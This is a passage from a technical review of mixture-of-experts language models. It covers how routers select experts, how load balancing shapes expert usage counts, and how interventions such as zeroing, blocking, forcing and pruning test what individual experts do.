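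In *KEEP*, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) ranked experts by the average size of their contributions (routing weight times the length of the output vector). In the three models they measured, 57% to 59% of the experts in the top quarter for the prompt were also in the top quarter for the answer. Two quarters chosen at random would overlap by 25% on average. Keeping only the experts that contributed most to the prompt would lose many of those that contribute most to the answer.

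To solve this, they used example prompts and answers to fit a linear predictor for each layer. The predictor estimates every expert's contribution to the answer from the whole pattern of selections on the prompt. The model then processed each prompt with all its experts but generated the answer with only the half that the predictor ranked highest. Models retained at least 99% of their original accuracy. Prompt routing therefore carries much information about the answer, but a researcher who looks only at the experts selected most often on the prompt will miss some of it.

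The difference between the two phases can be extreme in a model's last layers. In those layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost exactly the same experts to read a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam as it did to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested how much the unused experts mattered by keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen because the model used them most on a single hand-written paragraph. The model's prediction error on prompts from four subjects rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when the text also included an answer, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written the answer.

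A researcher who counted only prompt tokens would therefore have called 20 of the 32 experts in each of those layers nearly useless. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that gpt-oss's fixed reply format is the cause. Every reply opens with the same few formatting tokens, and the last layers may already be preparing them while the model reads the prompt, whatever its subject. In line with this, the similarity between unrelated texts decreased when they removed the chat formatting, and they found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B, a chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. The explanation also fits OLMoE, whose later layers tend to route by the upcoming token.

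### One subject or many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues describe two hypotheses about which properties of a hidden state lead the router to select a given expert. Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must receive several. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that those an expert receives are related, as anatomy, diseases and surgery are. Lasy and colleagues favour the superposed specialisation hypothesis, that they are largely unrelated.

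The second hypothesis is based on superposition, the tendency of neural networks to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features share neurons. Sharing does little harm when two features rarely occur together. Similarly, one expert could handle both bruises and electronic components, because few passages mention both. Lasy and colleagues add that load balancing within small batches may also spread each subject over many experts.

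Top-k selection also allows such mixtures. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) shows that when a router selects only one expert per token, the hidden states that reach an expert form a convex cone, so any hidden state between two of them would reach that expert too. With larger k, an expert can receive two groups of tokens without receiving the hidden states between them. Suppose k = 2 and expert A scores 1 on each of two tokens, while B scores 3 and 0 and C scores 0 and 3. The router selects A for both tokens. For a hidden state halfway between them, A still scores 1, but B and C each score 1.5, so the router selects B and C instead.

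Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind routing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Many of these directions, called features, are active on one recognisable kind of text. The dictionary had 32,768 features for OLMoE, with 32 active on each token, and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b, with 64 or 128 active.

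Their method, RouterInterp, links features to experts through the routing margin, which is an expert's score minus the score it must beat to enter the top k. They used gradients to estimate how much the margin would fall if a feature were absent, which is attribution because they did not actually remove the feature. They favoured features that supported the expert specifically on tokens where the router selected it. They then had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

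If every expert covered one subject, its 20 most predictive features should all fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Assigning the features to clusters at random would give

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

One expert in gpt-oss-20b had a mixture of features, including words for injuries such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

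Both reference points are rough. A single cluster is too strict a prediction for the domain hypothesis, because a medical expert could occupy several of the 50 clusters if, for example, anatomy and drugs were in different ones. The random figure assumes clusters of equal size. If five large clusters contained half of all features and the rest were split equally among the other 45, random assignment would give about 13.4 clusters, much closer to what Lasy and colleagues observed. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, which may break up groups of related features that several experts share. Even so, 11 clusters are more than a fifth of the total, which is hard to reconcile with one subject per expert.

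### How well the features predict routing

At layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that used the autoencoder's features predicted the selected experts with an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1. A classifier that used only the token's identity scored 0.30. At layer 11 of OLMoE, the scores were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.56, so the token's identity explains more of the routing there. These results help reconcile the studies that found that routing follows vocabulary with those that found an effect of context.

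Lasy and colleagues also tested whether a plain English description could predict routing. For each expert, they gave a language model examples of its 45 most predictive features, some from tokens the router sent to the expert and some from tokens it did not, and asked it to describe when the router selects the expert. A second model used the description to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contained tokens that had gone to the expert.

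| Basis for the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Frequent token pairs, summarised by a language model | 0.42 | – |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Lists of frequent tokens, the basis of many earlier claims about experts, do little better in gpt-oss-20b than always answering yes. Part of RouterInterp's lead comes from having a language model write the description, since a written summary of token pairs already reaches 0.42. The remaining gain comes from the features. But an F1 of 0.49 is still modest, and in one version of the test fewer than half of the passages that the second model matched to an expert's description had really gone to that expert. (Herbst and colleagues report higher scores for their own descriptions, but under an easier test.)

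### From selection to computation

A perfect score on this test would show only when the router selects an expert. The expert that receives both "bruised" and "diode" might apply a separate operation to each, or the same operation to both, such as preparing the model for the next part of a technical term. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing. Their clusters cannot answer this question because they are based on descriptions of the input.

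Experts' specialisms are clearer in their outputs. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could divide each feature's activation exactly among the experts, apart from a constant. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied on average 51% of the positive contributions, although the largest routing weight averaged only 23%. The features that an expert dominated tended to share a few themes. One expert's features were mostly about Java and Android, another's were about front-end web code, and other experts specialised in areas such as geometry.

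This seems to contradict RouterInterp, but the two studies measured different things in different models. An expert may receive many unrelated tokens and make a large contribution on only some of them. The studies also summarize experts differently. Zhuo and colleagues describe the themes that recur most among an expert's features, which can hide many rarer ones, while the cluster count gives rare and common themes equal weight. Zhuo and colleagues also rely on attribution rather than on removing experts.

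Neurons within a single expert may also specialise in different domains. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons in six models by the size of their contributions on text from different domains, such as medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6.25% of neurons in a layer overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15% to 24% between domains. Neurons that were in the top group for only one domain were concentrated in certain experts, and the router favoured those experts on text from that domain. The same experts also held neurons for other domains. If the router sends a line of code and a sentence about medicine to the same expert, its log contains the same entry for both, even though different neurons may contribute the most in each case.

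## How does load balancing change what the counts mean?

In almost every large mixture-of-experts model, training adjusts the router both to improve text prediction and to spread tokens about evenly across the experts. How much this balancing affects the counts depends on how engineers measure and enforce an even load.

### Why routers collapse

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. At the start of training, all the experts are about equally poor. Suppose the router happens to score expert A slightly higher than the others on most tokens. Expert A then gets most of the updates and improves faster, so the model predicts better when the router selects A, and training raises A's scores further. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a few experts soon dominate the layer and much of its capacity goes to waste.

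*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes routing collapse from a purely computational problem. The computational problem arises because large models keep their experts on different processors, and a layer can't finish until its busiest processor does. A model with a lopsided router would therefore be slow even if it predicted text well.

In a collapsed model, an expert's utilisation rate would be quite informative, because an expert that the router almost never selects has had almost no training. Load balancing removes this signal because it is designed to even out how often the router selects each expert.

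### A penalty for uneven use

An early remedy, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), was to add a penalty to the training objective that grew with the variation in load between experts. Most later models use a simpler penalty, the auxiliary loss

N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens the router sends to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router's softmax gives that expert.

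Suppose a layer has four experts and the router selects one per token. Expert A receives 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, and the average probabilities are the same as these shares. The loss is then

4 × (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 4 × 0.52 = 2.08.

It would be 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1 if the experts were used evenly, and 4 if the router sent every token to A with probability 1.

The share fᵢ is a count, which doesn't change smoothly with the router's weights, so training reduces the loss by changing Pᵢ. Each unit of probability on A adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to the loss, compared with 0.4 for any other expert. Training therefore pushes probability away from A, even when A is the best expert for a token.

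A low loss does not guarantee even counts. If the router gives A a probability of 0.28 on every token and the others 0.24 each, A still receives 100% of the tokens, but the loss is only 4 × 0.28 = 1.12. The loss will keep lowering A's probability until other experts start to receive tokens, and by then very small differences in score may decide the counts.

Engineers must also choose how much weight to give the balancing loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that too little weight let the router collapse and too much made the model predict worse. With the paper's compromise setting, the busiest expert in a layer of a one-billion-parameter model still received on average 72% more tokens than an even share.

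### Selecting by one number and weighting by another

Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed replacing the load-balancing loss with a bias for each expert, which the layer adds to the router's score before top-k selection. After each training batch, the bias falls by 0.001 for every expert that received more tokens than average and rises by 0.001 for every expert that received fewer. The bias affects only selection, so the routing weight still comes from the original score.

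The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a large model that uses this method. The model computes each score with a sigmoid, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and divides the selected experts' scores by their sum to get the routing weights. Here is an invented example with two experts selected per token.

| Expert | Router's score | Bias | Score used for selection | Selected | Routing weight |
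|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | yes | 0.52 |
| C | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.65 | yes | 0.48 |
| D | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | no | 0 |

The router scores A highest, but A is not selected for this token because it received too many earlier ones. C ranks first for selection but has a smaller weight than B, so a count of first choices depends on whether "first" means the highest selection score or the largest weight. The finished model keeps its biases, so they also affect the logs that researchers collect after training.

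The bias also weakens the link between selection and activity. Ahrac and colleagues found that experts respond more strongly to tokens on which the router scores them highly. An expert with a raised bias receives extra tokens on which its score is low. These tokens increase its utilisation rate but tend to lower its mean routing weight.

The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes an extreme case from preliminary experiments with 96 experts and one selected per token. In the lower layers, the load-balancing biases grew until the router's scores no longer influenced selection. One expert received almost half of all tokens and another received none. From the counts alone, a researcher might have concluded that the first expert had learned something very general.

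The method usually balances load much better than that. In the one-billion-parameter model, the excess load on the busiest expert fell from 72% to 4%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. When loads are this even, ranking experts by utilisation rate shows very little, at least on text like the training data.

Larger differences between experts' counts can reappear on text unlike the training mix. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists a change of subject matter as a cause of uneven load when people use the model. An expert's high utilisation rate on a test corpus may therefore show mainly that the corpus differs from the training mix. Balanced training also does not rule out a Standing Committee of experts that dominate on multiple-choice questions.

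### Why a batch of code spreads code everywhere

Every balancing method counts the load over some set of tokens. In large training runs, each processor handles a micro-batch of a few text sequences, and many micro-batches make up the global batch for one model update. Qiu and colleagues point out that most open-source training software computes the auxiliary loss within each micro-batch and then averages the results. A micro-batch often contains text from only one source.

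Suppose a global batch has four micro-batches of equal size, one each of code, mathematics, Chinese text and English fiction. The layer has four experts, and the router sends each kind of text to a different expert with probability 1. Over the global batch, every expert gets 25% of the tokens, so the loss is 1, the value for even use. Within each micro-batch, however, one expert gets every token, so the loss is 4, the highest possible value. Averaging the four micro-batch losses therefore also gives 4.

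If the loss uses micro-batches, the router can reduce it only by spreading each of the four kinds of text, including code, over all four experts. The router can still send different words to different experts, because every micro-batch contains many different words.

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect by training models with the load computed over different numbers of sequences. The models had 64 or 160 experts per layer, and the router selected four per token. Computing the load over more sequences adds little overhead, because processors need to share only one number per expert.

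| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced over | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 48.97 → 49.84 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 59.99 → 60.78 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 54.98 → 57.30 |

Global-batch balancing improved all three models and also changed the routing. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with micro-batch balancing none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the most-used experts for code.

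Computing the load over more of the batch also uses more tokens, which makes the estimate less noisy. To separate this effect from that of more varied text, Qiu and colleagues computed the load from a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch (8.038) and well below the micro-batch result (8.167). The benefit therefore came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Reducing the weight of the micro-batch loss to an eighth of its original value barely helped (8.159).

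The effect also depends on when the balancing setting changes. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching from balancing over two sequences to balancing over 512 after 10,000 steps gave a final perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for a model that used 512 throughout and 7.383 for one that used two. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing choices that settle early in training. If they are right, a finished model's counts may still reflect a setting that its developers stopped using long before training ended.

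The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has similar results. In one-billion-parameter models, the prediction error was 2.258 with an auxiliary loss computed on each sequence, and 2.253 with either a bias or an auxiliary loss computed on the whole batch. The set of tokens used for balancing therefore matters here, rather than the choice between a loss and a bias. Among 16-billion-parameter models, one with biases also showed stronger subject preferences than one trained with an auxiliary loss. As *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out, DeepSeek-V3 itself isn't entirely free of balancing losses. It still has a very small one computed on each sequence.

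Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why the Mixtral and OpenMoE developers found so little subject specialisation. For Mixtral, another possible explanation, given earlier, is that its experts probably began as copies of one network. Both may be true, and counts from the finished model cannot separate their effects. Developers often leave out the details needed to judge. For example, Lasy and colleagues note that even the batch size for gpt-oss is unreported.

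### What the router learns to ignore

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a theoretical explanation for the effect of small batches. They write each hidden state as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is what all the tokens in a batch have in common and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The ξᵢ average out to zero. Their simplified balancing loss is the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even split:

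‖(1/n) Σᵢ softmax(Phᵢ) − (1/N)**1**‖²,

where n is the number of tokens, N the number of experts, P the router's matrix and **1** a vector of ones.

When scores are small, the softmax is almost linear, and an expert's probability is roughly 1/N times (1 + its score − the average score). Averaging over the batch then removes the ξᵢ and leaves only the scores that μ produces. Suppose μ adds 0.2 to A's score, subtracts 0.2 from D's and doesn't affect B's or C's. The average probabilities are then about 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B and C, and 0.20 for D. They are equal only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, and then it doesn't affect selection.

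According to Proposition 2 of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, a router that nearly minimises the load-balancing loss ignores whatever the tokens in a batch share. If the whole batch is code, the router ignores the fact that the tokens are code, but it can use that fact to tell tokens apart when the batch is varied.

The proof considers only the balancing loss, whereas a real router is also trained to predict text. The proof also assumes that the router's scores are small, which gives all experts nearly equal probabilities. The loss it considers balances average probabilities rather than the selections that researchers count. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore expect real routers to reduce the influence of shared directions rather than eliminate it.

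They found some evidence of this in gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with an auxiliary loss. On 16 web passages, hidden states within a passage became more alike in deeper layers. After layer 11, however, the router's outputs did not become correspondingly more alike, and the router responded only weakly to the main direction the hidden states shared. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained with biases instead, didn't show this pattern.

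The comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two bias-trained models also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. A bias could also make suppression unnecessary, because if μ favours A on every token, lowering A's bias can even out the load without changing the router's weights. Training otherwise identical models with and without the loss would test the explanation, but Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick did not do this.

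Even if a router's choice of expert doesn't depend on whether a token is code, the selected expert can still process code differently from prose, because it receives the token's whole hidden state.

### Even use is not equal function

Even counts do not show that a layer's experts do similar work. Suppose again that four kinds of text each make up a quarter of a corpus. One router sends each kind to its own expert. Another always sends a given word to the same expert, whatever the text, and every expert handles a quarter of each kind. Both routers have utilisation rates of 25% and an auxiliary loss of 1, although the first has experts for subjects and the second has experts for words.

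In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure total routing diversity as the average divergence of each token's routing probabilities from the batch average. This total is exactly the sum of diversity between subjects and diversity within them. If both routers in the example are certain of every choice, each has a total of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The first router's diversity is all between subjects and the second's is all within them, but the auxiliary loss does not favour either router.

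In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained models for which they could say in advance what good subject routing would look like. The training text was Wikipedia in eight languages, including Korean, Thai and Arabic, with equal amounts of each. The models had one layer of 32 experts, with four selected per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. They measured evenness and specialisation separately:

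- Utilisation is Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/N), where the fᵢ are shares of the load that add up to 1. It is 1 when the load is even. For the shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55.
- Purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. With eight equally common languages and no specialisation it would be 12.5%.

For comparison, Falke and colleagues built a reference router that restricted tokens characteristic of one language to that language's four experts. When they applied this rule to every token, the model predicted worse than with learned routing. When they applied it to only about half the tokens and let the router choose freely for the rest, such as digits and punctuation, the model predicted better than with any learned router they tried. Some separation by language therefore helped, but the model with the strongest possible pattern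 in its counts did not predict best.

Across 98 configurations, the number of sequences used to balance the load mattered much more than the balancing method. With one sequence, purity rose only as utilisation fell, but with more sequences a model could have more of both. This advantage disappeared when each expert could take only a limited number of tokens from each processor and the excess tokens were dropped.

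Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary text, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All had a utilisation of about 0.96, but those that balanced over more sequences predicted better, especially on specialised text such as arXiv papers, so equally even use does not imply equally good experts. They attribute the improvement to specialisation, which is plausible given the results from the small models, but they could not measure purity the same way because ordinary text has no reference router.

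### Flat subject counts do not make experts interchangeable

Weak subject patterns don't show that the experts are interchangeable. In the example of the router that assigns words, each expert has the same share of every subject, yet swapping two experts would give each of them words it was never trained on. Li and colleagues argue that experts learn redundant functions when balancing gives them all a similar mixture of text, and this may well happen.

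Experiments in which the routing changes a great deal but the model's quality barely changes pose a more serious challenge. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia text with five kinds of learned routing. For example, some models selected 12 experts at once, while others selected four at a time in three successive steps. Over 15 runs, perplexity ranged only from 33.93 to 34.72. They call this equifinality, meaning that different means lead to the same end.

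They also tried routing that did not learn at all, in one run each.

| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Best of the five learned variants | 33.93 |
| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Fixed random routing | 35.03 |
| Hash routing | 36.04 |

Hash routing assigns experts by a fixed rule, as DeepSeek-V4 does in its first three mixture-of-experts layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested a version in which the rule depended on position. They describe the loss of quality as graceful because the model still worked reasonably well without a learned router.

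However, the gap isn't small by the standards of this field. Hash routing had 6% higher perplexity than the best of the five variants, whereas balancing over more sequences lowered perplexity by only 2% in Qiu and colleagues' 3.4-billion-parameter model. Both kinds of unlearned routing also did worse than an ordinary network with no experts and the same computation per token, so in this setting, having 1,024 experts per layer helped only with learned routing.

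The models are also a weak test of what experts can do. They have 76 to 84 million parameters, and each expert is a single neuron. The best of the five variants beat the network without experts by only 1.6%, so changing how the experts were used was unlikely to change quality much.

Perplexity measures the whole model, so two models can have similar perplexity even if their experts divide the work differently. Similar perplexity therefore doesn't show that the experts are interchangeable. Ternovtsii and Bilak draw a similar distinction, reporting that steering or suppressing individual experts in a companion study produced large and selective changes in output.

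They also compared models trained from two random starting points, using the 20 vocabulary words that each expert's output most favoured. An expert's closest match in the other model had an average overlap of 0.13 to 0.15, or about five shared words. They call this roughly 500 times chance, but that baseline is for a single random pair of experts. The best of 1,024 candidates would usually share one word by chance, given a vocabulary of about 32,000. The overlap is real but far less striking than their figure implies, and it suggests that much of the division of labour differs from one training run to the next.

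### Training the counts to show subjects

Developers can also train a router to separate subjects. Li and colleagues kept the usual balancing loss and added a second loss that uses subject labels. For each subject in a batch, they averaged the router's probabilities over all the text with that label. The second loss is lower when these averages differ more, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

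They trained models with up to 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. In the largest model, the average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks rose from 35.59 to 36.34 with three labels, one for each source, and to 36.65 with 49 narrower topics. They also report lower prediction error.

The benchmark gains are small and uneven. With three labels, scores fell on four of the seven benchmarks, and almost all of the average gain came from two sets of school science questions. Most scores were in the low thirties, on tests where guessing gives about 25%. The results suggest that separating subjects can help a model a little, but they are weaker evidence of what any one expert does.

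Subject counts are especially hard to interpret in such a model. The new loss applies to the router's probabilities and does not directly require experts to compute anything different. If the router sends most mathematics to one group of experts, this shows first of all that the loss worked. Those experts will probably adapt to mathematics because they see so much of it, but we would still need to test how much the model depends on them for mathematics and whether other experts could do the same work.

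## How can an expert's function be tested directly?

Researchers test how much a model depends on an expert by changing the expert's contribution and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. There are several ways to change the contribution, and because they test different things, they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same expert.

### Intervening on one layer

Suppose the router selects three experts, A, B and C, with routing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each expert's output be a single number, 2 for A and 1 each for B and C. The layer's output is then

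0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.5.

Setting A's output to zero leaves a layer output of 0.5. If the researcher also rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, they become 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is 1.0. Removing A therefore reduces the layer's output by two thirds or by one third, depending on whether the researcher rescales the other weights.

Now add a fourth expert, D, which the router ranks just below C and whose output would be 4. Let the router's softmax probabilities for A, B, C and D be in the ratio 5:3:2:1.

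| Intervention | Layer's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – |
| Set A's output to zero | 0.5 | How much does the prediction depend on A if the rest of the layer stays the same? |
| Replace A's output with its average, here 2 | 1.5 | Does A's response to this particular token matter? |
| Block A, so that D steps in | 1.5 | Can other experts take A's place? |
| Double A's weight | 2.5 | Would more of A help or hurt? |
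| Force D on with 96% of the weight | 3.9 | Can D push the output in a given direction? |
| Prune A permanently | 1.5 for this token | Can the model do without A on all text? |

Zeroing and averaging give different results here because A outputs 2 on every token. The layer needs that constant contribution, but A does nothing specific to this token. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that replacing a component's output with its average deletes only the information that varies between texts.

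*MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shrinks models by replacing experts that have low routing weights and steady outputs. Each is replaced with a fixed vector, its average output over the tokens it receives, and the routing weights stay unchanged. Replacing a quarter of OLMoE's experts this way lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 66.6% to 61.0%. A method that removed experts entirely lowered accuracy to 50.1%, but that method also chose different experts, so the use of averages may not explain the whole difference.

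To block A, a researcher sets its router score to minus infinity before top-k selection. B, C and D then get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the output is 1.5 again. A researcher who only blocked A might conclude that it did nothing, although it had supplied two thirds of the output and the other experts made up for its absence.

Scaling an expert's weight affects only the tokens for which the router already selects that expert. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) describes multiplying the weights of the experts most closely associated with the marker that opens a model's reasoning. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), raising the weights of experts linked to mathematics improved three models' mathematical results. As with the similar experiment by Do and colleagues, the gain doesn't show that these experts specialise in mathematics.

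Forcing an expert on tests what it can do on tokens that would not normally reach it. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found the top-scoring expert in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B for the colon in clock times. They then added a constant to those experts' scores while the model continued Python code after a colon. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote, whereas forcing on a random expert in each layer produced 2%. The selected experts can make the model write digits, but the test doesn't show that the model relies on them when it writes a time. Forcing can also be useful in practice. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports better performance in other languages after promoting middle-layer experts that the model often uses for tasks in English.

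Permanent pruning deletes experts for every token, usually many at once and in every layer. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) split the resulting error in a layer into two parts. One comes from substituting new experts for the deleted ones, and the other from changing the weights of the experts that remain. A pruning result therefore measures how good the substitutes are as well as what the deleted experts did.

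### Attribution is an estimate

Attribution measures an expert's contribution without changing the computation. In the example, A accounts for 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 of the layer's output of 1.5. That share is exact, but A's effect on the model's prediction also depends on all the later layers. Researchers often estimate this effect with a gradient, which measures how fast the loss (the model's prediction error) would change if the layer's output changed slightly.

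*Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) compared such estimates with real interventions in OLMoE. For each token tested, Li kept the eight selected experts and their total weight fixed, gave all of that weight to one expert at a time, and measured the loss on the text that followed. The gradient estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.595 with the measured effects, and they identified the best of the eight experts 50.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

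The routing weights did far worse. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.030, and the expert with the largest weight was the best choice in only 17.2% of cases. An expert's weight is therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be on its own. The weights may still work well for combining eight experts, because giving one expert all the weight is an extreme change.

### When the other weights matter

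In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the effect of disabling experts depends on how the remaining weights are treated. In every layer of five models, they disabled the half of the experts with the lowest activation on a sample of web text. For each model they disabled the same experts in four ways and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

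| Model | Intact | Zeroed | Zeroed, other weights rescaled to 1 | Blocked, weights recomputed | Blocked, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.89 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 | 232.77 | 352.42 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 | 45.20 | 16.64 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.89 | 112.63 | 73.98 | 44.26 | 10,301.60 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | 9.22 | 256.08 | 186.57 | 73.28 | 4,095.87 |
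| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 | 10.90 | 111.84 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaling the weights of the surviving experts raised perplexity from 17 to more than 258,000, even though the set of surviving experts did not change. In Qwen3, rescaling made almost no difference.

The explanation is how each model computed weights in training. Qwen3 and the Granite models make the selected experts' weights add up to 1, whereas in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite they add up to less than 1. Suppose A, B and C had weights of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, in the same proportions as before. The intact layer would output 0.6, and zeroing A would leave 0.2. Rescaling the other two weights to add up to 1 would raise the output to 1.0, so removing an expert would increase the layer's output.

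This rescaling does great damage even when researchers disable no experts. Cheng and colleagues also varied how many experts OLMoE selects for each token. With four instead of the usual eight, perplexity was 15.28 under the model's own rule and 27,852 with rescaling. The Standing Committee study rescaled the remaining weights in DeepSeek-V2-Lite after suppressing a few experts. If it rescaled them to add up to 1, the rescaling may have caused part of the collapse it reported.

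Qwen3 and the Granite models are instead harmed by leaving the weights unscaled after blocking. But even methods that follow a model's training rule can give different results. The two kinds of blocking select the same replacements at a given layer for the same hidden state, but only one still counts the disabled experts in the softmax, which changes the size of the weights. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity was 45 when the softmax left them out and 17 when it counted them, whereas in OLMoE leaving them out was better.

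A change in the total routing weight can also hide a real effect. When Athmaram and colleagues repeated the clock-time test on OLMoE, forcing the experts on raised the total from about 0.4 to about 0.98, and the model wrote no more digits than before. When they held the total at its normal level, digits rose from 4% to 28% of the output.

### Why a result can mislead

An expert can matter and still show no effect when a researcher removes it, because other experts or later layers can compensate. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts that Qwen3 had selected by itself for text about religion or clock times. This did not reliably damage the predictions more than removing a control expert did. The researchers suggest compensation as one explanation. For clock times, the model also already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%, so a small effect might barely have changed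 that probability.

Blocking an expert that the router rarely selects may have no effect, even if no other expert compensates for it. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert associated with time words lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%, but blocking an expert for cardinal numbers had no effect. The router had rarely selected the number expert on the test prompts, so the result shows little about what that expert does.

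A large effect can also be misleading if the intervention gives later layers hidden states unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant later components, and that replacing its output with an average is less likely to do this. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists other replacements, such as the component's output on a different, randomly chosen text.

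Forcing an expert on carries the same risk. The experts that Athmaram and colleagues forced on received about 96% of their layer's routing weight, whereas the top expert normally gets about 42%. They therefore tried lower weights in a test with experts associated with religious words. Religious words were 3.45 times as likely as without the intervention when the weight was about 55%, but the effect disappeared at about 27%.

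Adding up the effects of removing experts one at a time can also underestimate the effect of removing them together. In the first example, zeroing B changes the output by 0.3, zeroing C by 0.2, and zeroing both by 0.5. If the damage grows with the square of the change, it is 0.09 for B and 0.04 for C, but 0.25 for both, almost twice the sum. Tseng and colleagues estimate damage this way, with a term for each expert and each pair. In the model GLM-4.5-Air, the pair terms were on average a third as large as the single-expert terms, and there are many more pairs than experts. Their formula uses only the lengths of the outputs, so it overstates the damage when two experts' outputs cancel.

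In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight selected experts at one token and one layer, starting with the most heavily weighted. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average, equivalent to an 8% fall in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, removing one expert raised the loss by an average of 0.082 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

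The averages hide large differences between tokens. Even in the last layer, the median increase after seven removals was below 0.02 nats. But for one token in twenty the increase was at least 2.63 nats, making the correct token at least about 14 times less likely. An expert that matters greatly for a few tokens could therefore look dispensable on average.

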